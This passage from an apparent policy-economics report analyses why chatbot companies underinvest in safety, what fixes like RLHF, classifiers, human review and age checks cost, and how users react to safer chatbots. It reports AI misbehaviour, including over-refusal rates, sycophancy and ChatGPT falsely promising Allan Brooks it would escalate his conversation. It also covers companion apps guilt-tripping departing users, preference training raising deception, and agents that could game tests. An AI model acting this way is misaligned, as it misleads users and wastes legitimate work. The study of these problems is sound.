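An appendix relaxes this assumption for per-token fees. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider charges more but does the same amount of safety training. New liability encourages training by making avoidable accidents more expensive, but it also discourages training by making the product less profitable. For example, a law that raises the cost of avoidable accidents by half still increases training unless its charge for unavoidable accidents is more than a third of the gap between the most any customer would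 pay and the cost of serving them with a perfect model. Liability for failures that nobody knows how to fix could therefore reduce spending on safety.

For a consumer chatbot, the provider and the firm are one company, so there is no access fee to negotiate. This removes one cause of underinvestment, and the formula for k_m should apply roughly to the company as a whole. Three rival chatbots with a γ of 0.8 would also buy 1.53 times the training that maximises their combined profit.

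But accidents in Tsoy's model only cost the firm money, while some failures of consumer chatbots also bring money in. Suppose that sycophancy costs a company $10 million in scandals and lawsuits at the baseline level of safety, but earns it $6 million by bringing users back, and that training reduces both by the same proportion. The company then acts as if A times b were $4 million and buys 632 training examples instead of 1,000. If sycophancy earned it $10 million or more, it would buy none. Competition wouldn't help, because rivals would have the same incentive.

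Tsoy also leaves out catastrophes, since the accident-cost curve describes only small, frequent errors that become rarer as a company collects examples of them.

Market welfare is incomplete too, because it ignores the harm that accidents do to consumers beyond what fines cover. Another appendix adds this harm. If it is as large as the firms' own accident costs and training reduces both equally, the five firms in the earlier example buy 72% of the best amount of training, rather than 97%. If it is nine times as large, they buy 34%. However, counting consumer harm can lower the best amount of training when most accidents are of a kind that training can't prevent. Training makes the product cheaper to supply, so people use it more and suffer more of those accidents.

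### Harm that never reaches the company's accounts

How much of the harm a company pays for depends on the kind of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. Its example is an AI system that helps someone make sexual images of a person without their consent. The victim, not the developer, suffers the psychological and social harm.

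The effects of these features multiply. Suppose that half the harm from a chatbot can be traced to it, that half the victims of traceable harm claim compensation, and that they receive it five years later. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year then acts as if it bore only 16% of the harm. With β at 1, it buys 39% of the safety training it would buy if it paid for all the harm immediately, and accidents are about 2.5 times as frequent. The company would probably bear an even smaller share of the harm from a companion app that makes people lonelier.

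Lawyers may struggle to close the gap. The same report notes that several parties share responsibility for an AI product: the model's developer, the company that built the application, the organisation that deployed it and the user. Outsiders also know little about how developers manage risk, so it is hard to link an injury to a particular design decision.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, argues, like Kolt, that competition discourages developers from paying for safety that mostly benefits others. It adds that other dangerous industries rely on mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, which are new or absent for AI. These claims are judgements rather than measurements, but they match what the formulas predict for any company that bears a small share of the harm.

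### How a weak rule can backfire

A minimum safety standard is one possible remedy when companies bear too little of the harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak standard can reduce safety when it applies only to downstream firms.

In the simplest version of their analysis, a provider raises a product to some level of safety and a downstream firm raises it further. Revenue equals the final safety level, so customers do pay for safety. The cost to each company is the square of the amount it adds. If the two have agreed to split the revenue equally, the results are as follows:

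| Rule | Provider adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Finished product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.50 and finished product 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Under the weak rule, the provider knows that the firm must reach 0.49 whatever the provider does, so it stops investing and leaves all the work to the firm. The firm accepts this because it still makes a tiny profit. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was without any rule. With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, reducing safety by up to a quarter.

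The stricter pair of rules makes both companies richer and the product twice as safe. Without rules, they could promise each other to invest more, but each would then profit by breaking the promise. Regulation makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

Backfiring doesn't occur in Tsoy's analysis, where a standard below the firms' own choice changes nothing. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after training the model, so it earns less if it has skimped, whereas Laufer and colleagues fix the split of revenue before anyone invests. The danger of backfiring therefore seems greatest where long-term contracts set the price in advance. It doesn't arise for a company that makes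 and sells its own chatbot, but it could for a companion app that rents a model from someone else.

### Careless rivals

A safety standard can also help a company's less careful competitors. *Safety versus performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2025) compares an established company with a newcomer. Each has a set of training questions and decides how many to label with the most useful answer and how many with the safest. The established company has to be safer because the press and regulators watch it more closely.

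The safe answers pull the established company's model away from the most useful ones, and collecting more data can't remove that pull. The newcomer can therefore match the model's performance with less data, unless the established company's dataset is small. In a middle range of dataset sizes, a tenfold increase in the established company's data raises the amount the newcomer needs only about 5.6 times, based on an estimate of how quickly language models learn from data. Beyond that range, the amount the newcomer needs stops growing.

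Research that lowers the alignment tax, the performance a company gives up for safety, would protect a careful company from newcomers. If a company with a practically unlimited dataset could halve this tax, a newcomer without any safety requirement would need roughly 7.7 times as much data to catch up. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to reduce the tax even if customers never notice safety itself.

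Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that all users want the same things and choose the best-performing chatbot, and that companies don't compete on price. They also use a simple statistical model in place of a real language model. An earlier version of the paper, *Safety vs. Performance* (2024), warned that the newcomers' advantage leads to "a race to the bottom for safety". Tsoy's results are more optimistic, partly because Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes a chatbot less useful. If it does, k_m overstates how much safety a profit-seeking company would buy.

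A company may cut safety to move faster even when it bears the risk itself. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies race for a prize over an average of nine rounds. A company moves forward 1 step in a careful round of development and 1.5 in a careless one. In any single round, a company earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does, but each careless round adds to the risk that it will lose everything it has earned, including the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that when people played a two-player race of this kind, falling behind drove them to make unsafe choices. This suggests that chatbot companies losing users to a rival are under the most pressure to skip testing.

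Companies may show more restraint when a disaster would ruin all of them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. The risk of disaster grows as the leading model moves further past the limit of what safety research can handle, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. When the firms are equally advanced, both pause if they are only a little past that limit but race if they are far past it. Each further step adds as much danger as the last, or less, so a firm far past the limit has little to gain by stopping. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in a similar analysis by Fudenberg and Koh, restraint is harder when firms can hide how capable their models are.

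*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also divides the pressure to race into three parts: companies value early profits more than late ones, they ignore the harm a disaster would do to others, and they want to beat their rivals. Liability mainly addresses the harm to others. A company that had to pay for every injury it caused would still lose customers if it delayed a release for testing and its competitor didn't.

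## What safety fixes cost to build and run

The hypothetical company with ten million users paid 2 cents per user per month for its fix. Some real fixes cost much less, and one of the earliest improved the product and could have made it cheaper to run.

### Training on human feedback

That early fix was RLHF. GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the start of 2022, had learned to continue text from the internet, so it often failed to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI retrained it with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked different answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model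 scored highly.

The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The computing needed for each token grows roughly with the number of parameters, so a company could have served the preferred answers for around 1% of the cost. The final stage of retraining the largest version took 1.6% as much computing as training GPT-3 had.

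InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several tests of reading and translation, a loss known as an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on into the new training, but the model still lagged on translation and two of the reading tests. The smallest InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than a model of the same size without the new training, so a company that chose it to save money would have missed the gain in truthfulness.

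The contractors mostly rewarded obedience. When a task required the model to stick to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that request it produced no less, and when asked to be toxic it produced much more. So RLHF was a cheap way to improve controllability, which customers wanted anyway. We can infer much less from InstructGPT about the cost of stopping a chatbot from doing something its user wants.

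Human feedback has also become a continuing expense. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies to real users, partly to make it less sycophantic. Paying 500 contractors $60,000 a year would cost $30 million annually, or 2.5 cents per weekly user. The work also puts users' privacy at risk, because OpenAI tries to remove personal details before contractors read the chats but admits that some get through.

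Retraining can greatly reduce a specific weakness. According to *Toward Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots*, an update to GPT-5 in late 2025 raised the share of desirable replies in OpenAI's own test of mental-health crises from 27% to 92%. In conversations about suicide, the share rose from 77% to 91%. The remaining 9% are presumably harder to fix, since the same training didn't fix them.

### Filters

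A filter has to check every exchange, so most of its cost comes from running it. The best-documented examples are the filters that Anthropic uses to stop Claude from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The 2025 version increased computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated such computing costs by counting the tokens in 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges from Claude.ai.

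The 2025 filters examined requests and answers separately. Anthropic found that a filter reading both together worked better but needed 50% more computing. To reduce the computing, it added a probe, a tiny program that uses numbers Claude has already computed while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no extra computing and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger filter. Since a false alarm from the probe leads to a second check rather than a refusal, Anthropic can make it very sensitive without annoying users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the finished system needs a fortieth of the computing that the full filter would need to read everything.

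The free ChatGPT user who asks five questions a day, at a computing cost of about 24 cents a month, gives a sense of what these percentages mean:

| | 2025 filters | 2026 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Cost for this user | 5.7 cents a month | 0.24 cents a month |
| Time between wrongful refusals | 53 days | 400 days |

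The 2025 filters would have cost almost 6 cents a month, compared with the 2 cents in the hypothetical example, and the 2026 filters cost about a quarter of a cent. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measured the lower refusal rate on a month of traffic to Sonnet 4.5 but calculated the 1% added cost for Opus 4.0. Opus is expensive to run, so the same filter would probably add a larger percentage to the cost of a small model. But even if it added 5%, the filter would cost the provider only about a cent a month for this user.

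A low average can hide a serious problem for a few customers. If a filter refuses 5% of the harmless questions from biologists, who make up 1% of users, and none from anybody else, the average is 0.05%. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences, some for toxins and some harmless:

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
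| Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

Some of these refusals may come from the models' own training rather than from a filter. Still, Opus refused nearly as many of the toxins as Sonnet with about a sixth as many wrongful refusals, so similarly cautious models can differ a lot in how often they over-refuse, which a biology company would surely notice.

A provider's caution can also raise costs for downstream firms. A firm that wants to detect abusive posts has to run them through a model, and a model trained to avoid abusive material may refuse to process them. *GMP* (2026) reports a preliminary test of this task in which GPT-oss 20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, failed to answer in more than 90% of cases. It usually returned an empty reply, which the researchers attribute to safety training, though some of the empty replies could have been technical faults.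 Either way, a firm would have to find another model to detect abusive posts.

Building a filter used to require people to read terrible things. According to The Deep Dive's summary of a TIME investigation, OpenAI signed contracts worth about $200,000 in 2021 with Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers labelled descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture for $1.32 to $2 an hour. One worker reported disturbing visions afterwards. The safety fix harmed people outside OpenAI, which was part of why it cost so little. Anthropic instead trained its filters on examples that a model generated from written rules about what Claude may and may not discuss.

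Small, specialised programs have also made over-refusal cheaper to measure. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) built one that sorts refusals by type for half a cent per 1,000, compared with about $10 using GPT-4o. The program agreed with the majority of human judges only 52% of the time, about as often as the best large models did.

### People who read the flagged chats

A person has to judge whether a user is about to hurt someone, whereas a filter can block a recipe for poison on its own. In the process that OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes, automated systems flag an account, and trained staff read the conversation and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They send a small number of cases for deeper investigation, and the company tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible threat to others.

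The number of chats makes them difficult to review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

A large enough team of reviewers would cost OpenAI roughly $390 million a year. The company estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal intent or excessive attachment to the chatbot. At ChatGPT's present size, that is 1.8 million people a week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the work would take 150,000 hours a week, or 3,750 full-time staff, assuming pay of $50 an hour. The total is less than 1% of OpenAI's revenue at its November 2026 run rate, but between 13% and 20% of what it earns from ads. Reviewing false alarms, threats of violence and fraud would add to the cost.

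Finding the worrying chats is much cheaper than acting on them. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler analysed the million-word conversation in which ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter, that he had made a world-changing discovery. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. A model as cheap as GPT-5.6 Luna could read the whole conversation once for about 27 cents at developer prices. When Brooks finally asked ChatGPT to report the problem to OpenAI, it falsely promised to escalate the conversation for internal review.

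OpenAI's alerts to parents depend on both software and human reviewers. In October 2026, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. OpenAI could fix this fairly cheaply if the software missed the chats, but it would need more staff if the chats were waiting for a reviewer.

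### Age checks

An age check costs little to run, but its mistakes inconvenience adults, who are more likely than children to pay for a subscription. OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages in January 2026 (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). Since August, accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18 have received ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

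OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* concedes that the method "is not perfect". It can move an adult into the teenage version even if they gave their date of birth when they signed up and have used the adult version before. To return to the adult version, they have to prove their age to Persona, an outside company that may ask for an official document or a video selfie. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults resented having to hand over more personal information because of the chatbot's mistake. OpenAI stops estimating a user's age once they have verified it, so each adult should have to do this only once.

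Even an accurate age check would misclassify many adults, because adults outnumber teenagers. Suppose that 10% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are under 18, and that the check catches 90% of them and misclassifies 2% of adults. The teenage version would then have 108 million teenagers and 22 million adults, so about one in six of its users would be there by mistake. OpenAI could misclassify fewer adults by requiring stronger evidence that a user is young, but it would then miss more teenagers. It could also ask every user for a document proving their age, which would be more accurate but would bother a billion adults instead of 22 million.

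### Why a repair may not hold

All of these prices are based on the assumption that a fix keeps working. There is reason to doubt this, because OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can degrade in long conversations. A model may refuse a dangerous request in its first reply and agree to it after several hundred messages. Tests that use short conversations are cheaper, but they won't detect this problem.

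Some dangers also become visible only over time, because each message looks harmless by itself. OpenAI says it has trained ChatGPT to recognise such patterns, most recently in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A separate filter that looks for them must also read the earlier messages, so its cost can grow with the square of the conversation's length. If each exchange is 500 tokens and the filter rereads the whole conversation after each one, it processes 27,500 tokens over ten exchanges and about 2.5 million over a hundred. At Luna's price, the cost for Brooks's conversation would rise from 27 cents to about $360. A company can avoid most of this cost by checking less often, keeping a running summary or using probes, which reuse work the model has already done.

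A repair may also fail because training in one situation doesn't always affect behaviour in others. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A company with this problem has to pay for a separate repair in each context.

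Some safety training carries over to situations unlike the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas, even though facing a dilemma is quite different from advising someone else about one. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. But training directly on cases that resembled the test improved the models' behaviour only on the test, and not in separate audits.

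These findings are compatible, since Lindsey wrote only "often" and Kutasov and colleagues got different results from different kinds of training. Lindsey was writing seven months after them at the same company, so the better kinds of training had evidently not solved the problem. A company that wants more than a higher test score also has to pay for separate audits.

### AI agents that look for fixes

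Researchers' time is a large part of the cost of a new fix, and AI may soon make that research much cheaper. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents at Anthropic worked as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

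This implies that the cost of fixing a failure will fall fastest where a computer can score the result, because an agent can then try hundreds of methods and keep whatever works, with computing as the only expense. The methods may not work on the much larger models that companies sell, or keep working through long conversations. Agents may also find training that raises a test score without improving anything else, so someone still has to design tests that are hard to game. The study gives little reason to expect lower costs for fixing failures that nobody knows how to measure.

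Lower prices improve safety less when a failure is harder to fix. In Tsoy's model, if β is 1, a tenfold fall in the price of training examples leads a firm to buy enough of them to cut accidents by 68%. If β is 0.05, the firm buys nine times as many examples, but accidents fall by only about 10%. Agents would help much more with these hard-to-fix failures if they found methods that raised β.

### One-off and per-conversation costs

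A company pays some of these costs once for each model or product and others every time people use it:

| Fix | One-off cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Ratings, research and computing for each new model | Almost none, unless answers get longer |
| Filter | Training examples and testing | About 1% of computing in Anthropic's case, down from 24% |
| Human review | Recruitment and training | Wages for every flagged chat |
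| Age check | Software that estimates age | An identity check for each adult it gets wrong |

One-off costs favour large companies. A $10 million retraining project costs less than a cent per weekly user of ChatGPT, but 50 cents per user for a companion app with 20 million users. These costs should fall as artificial examples replace human labels and AI agents take over more of the research. However, companies have to repeat much of the work whenever they release a new model.

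The computing cost of filtering each conversation is falling even faster, because filters now need a smaller share of a chatbot's computing and that computing is cheaper. Before OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, a filter using the same 1% of computing would have cost five times as much. The cost of human review, however, rises with the number of users and with wages, and a better filter may increase it further by finding more conversations that someone should read.

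## Experiments and surveys on whether users reward safer chatbots

A fix costs money to build and run, and users may also leave because of it. The hypothetical company with ten million users began to lose money once a fix drove away a little over 1.5% of them. Researchers have studied how users react by giving people different versions of a chatbot and recording which they prefer.

### Flattery in a single conversation

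Much of this research is about sycophancy, because users may enjoy it even when it harms them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

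Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being one of the posters and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a version of GPT-4o that approved of what they had done, and the others got one that disapproved.

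After the live conversations, people who had used the approving version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher and trusted it more. Their ratings of how likely they were to use it again for similar questions were 13% higher, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Part of the harm falls on the friend or relative who never used the chatbot and doesn't get an apology.

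Two simple remedies did little to reduce the chatbot's influence on participants' judgement. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI rather than a person had written it, but it swayed them just as much. Giving the reply a neutral, machine-like tone didn't noticeably weaken its effect either.

These results probably overstate what a company would lose by making its chatbot less flattering. In an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers report telling the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and few companies would want to sell a chatbot like that. The experiments included no neutral chatbot, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments also measured people's intentions after a single conversation,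 which may differ from what they would do a month later.

### Three weeks of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly about a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots: one agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed with them, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

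The other 45% preferred a chatbot that didn't flatter them, which is a lot of potential customers. A company could keep both groups by offering a choice of styles. But the people who most need to hear an objection might well pick the flattering style, so this would help retention more than safety.

Ibrahim and colleagues partly tested whether people tire of flattery, as defenders of the market might argue they will. They assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had up to twelve conversations about personal matters. People with the flattering version consistently found it more helpful and felt better after using it than people with the neutral version. They also felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

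Meanwhile, they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. A company is unlikely ever to lose money over a small loss like this, because it is spread over many people and hard to trace to its cause.

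About 16% of the people with a chatbot dropped out, with no significant difference between the versions. But this is poor evidence about churn, because participants earned a $10 bonus for completing all twelve sessions. The bonus gave people who disliked the challenging chatbot a reason to keep using it that ChatGPT users don't have.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives a hint of real quitting. In its experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three had to be even. A chatbot then showed them further examples. When it chose examples that fitted their current guess, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 5.9% with ordinary GPT-5.1 and 29.5% when the examples were random sets of even numbers.

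Random examples taught people the most, but more people also seem to have dropped out of that version than any other. About 18 people with random examples (16.1%) gave no final rating of their confidence, compared with about 2 (1.8%) of those whose examples always fitted their guess. However, the whole task took about five minutes and paid $1.10, and people may find random numbers annoying for reasons unrelated to flattery.

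Some users notice flattery and object to it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One person tested ChatGPT by proposing deliberately weak business ideas, which it praised. Others put the same question to ChatGPT and to Claude or Gemini, or asked it in two ways to see whether the answer changed. By a rough keyword count, 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about flattery. But some people coping with trauma or isolation wanted a chatbot that affirmed them.

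Comparing ChatGPT with Claude is a step towards switching, and the market argument depends on users doing this. But the posts don't show how common such comparisons are, because Noshin and colleagues searched for discussions of flattery, and people who never notice flattery have no reason to post about it.

### How much flattery users want

A company can adjust by degrees how agreeable its chatbot is. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be gently agreeable, and one to agree almost regardless of the facts. The fourth had no such instructions.

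The researchers first ran the four versions through standard tests, including one in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each talked with one version about three political questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated that version on a five-point scale.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version |
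|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Gently agreeable | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Agrees almost regardless | 8.7% | +0.52 |

People liked the accuracy-first version least. They also found it less respectful than the other three, although it was instructed to remain respectful, and trusted it less than the ordinary version. They became less sure of themselves in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version. A good adviser will sometimes have this effect, and people may not appreciate it.

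However, the two flattering versions did no better than the ordinary one. If this holds for commercial chatbots, a company gains little approval by making an already agreeable model more agreeable. It could remove the excess without losing approval, unless it made the model less agreeable than usual. With about 50 people per version, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

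The accuracy-first version may also have lost points for its tone. Naveed and Fain didn't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of a cold tone. A company can train a model to disagree more warmly, but if people dislike the disagreement itself, the model will still lose some of its appeal however tactful it is.

Disliking the chatbot didn't make people talk to it less. They averaged between 3.3 and 3.6 exchanges per discussion with every version. In a separate experiment, 198 people used the four versions to improve emails, such as a complaint about the wrong headphones. The number of exchanges and the quality of the finished emails barely differed between versions. So lower satisfaction doesn't necessarily mean lower engagement, at least when people have a task to finish.

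### What a refusal costs

A less flattering chatbot still gives the user an answer. A refusal often leaves them with nothing, and they dislike it much more.

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a program to recognise refusals and separate ethical ones from technical ones, in which the model lacked the ability or information to answer.

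| Type of answer | Comparisons won | Won when the other model answered normally |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Normal answers win less than half the time because voters can also declare a tie. Ethical refusals did better when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request.

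Each refusal greatly lowers a chatbot's chance of winning a comparison, but the effect on a company depends on how many harmless requests its chatbot refuses. Anthropic's 2025 filters wrongly refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. If each refusal cut the chance of winning from 36% to 8%, those filters would lower the model's overall win rate by about 0.1 percentage points. The 2026 filters, which refused 0.05%, would lower it by about 0.01 points, and a filter that refused 5% would lower it by 1.4 points.

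The votes probably exaggerate the penalty for refusing, because a voter sees another model's answer right beside the refusal. An ordinary user would have to open another app to compare. The votes also count everyone equally, including swindlers and others whose requests the model was right to refuse, and their votes against a refusal are a sign that the fix worked.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used data from the same website, now called LMArena, to estimate how refusals affect market share. Their statistical model predicts both whether people make risky requests and which model's answers they prefer. Proprietary models, which companies keep under their own control, gave better answers and held larger shares, but they refused more often. This let weaker open models compete for the risky requests. If every model had to follow the same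 rules, the proprietary ones would probably gain share. A careful company could therefore benefit from regulation that binds its rivals, though it might not want some of the customers it would win back.

A company can also make refusals less unpleasant. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 participants judged 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Flat refusals drew the worst reactions. Giving general information without the details needed to act on it cut negative reactions by more than half. Participants' judgments evidently depended much more on how the chatbot responded than on whether a refusal was justified. The type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found it, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%.

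This also matters for hallucination, because one way to reduce it is to train a chatbot to admit when it doesn't know. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but overall satisfaction was still slightly lower than with a chatbot that never refused. The refusals didn't significantly lower satisfaction with the chatbot's other answers, so users seem to judge the individual reply more harshly, not the whole product.

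### Making it hard to say goodbye

Flattery and over-refusal are often side effects of training, but companion apps also use tactics that directly prolong a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user says goodbye.

Researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion chatbot and then said it was leaving, 200 times on each of six apps. Five of the apps used guilt, curiosity or pressure to try to keep the user in 37% of cases. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with 26.5% for Character.AI and 31% for Replika. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never did this. It was also the only one that sold no premium extras, which fits the idea that revenue encourages the tactic, although one app isn't enough to prove it.

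De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactic works. After chatting with a chatbot for 15 minutes, 1,161 people said goodbye and got either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange from an invented app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it.

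| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

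All five replies kept people talking, but three also made them significantly more likely to want to quit. This is the clearest evidence that a company can raise engagement now but lose users later. However, the curiosity hook, which kept people longest, didn't make them any more likely to want to quit, to warn others about the app, or to think that someone should sue the company. Users punish clumsy manipulation, so a company that listens to them may simply learn to manipulate more skilfully.

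Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hook, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the continued conversations and found that 75% of the users had repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. A company that counts messages in an A/B test would record these extra messages as higher engagement.

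The tactic pays only if the extra messages bring in more money than the extra churn loses. At the 0.16 cents per answer estimated earlier for a free ChatGPT user, answering 3.4 extra messages costs about half a cent, so they must eventually lead to ads or purchases. Suppose an app normally loses 3% of its users a month, and a needy farewell raises this to 4%. The average user then stays for 25 months instead of 33. To make up for that, the app would have to earn a third more from each user every month, and an extra half minute of conversation probably wouldn't bring in that much.

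The real increase in churn is unknown, because nobody in these experiments both stayed longer and later quit. The people who said they intended to quit had only read a few lines from a fictional app. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year may be more forgiving, or may find the guilt much harder to resist.

### Training a model to win customers

A company might also make a chatbot manipulative unintentionally, by training it on whichever texts an audience prefers. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, each based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 invented characters, who chose between pairs of texts. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning texts, in some cases adding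 the audience's comments.

Another model, GPT-4o, checked the results for deception and other harmful content. It found more of it after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. These are some of the results for training that included comments:

| Model and task | Wins against the untrained model | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
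| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
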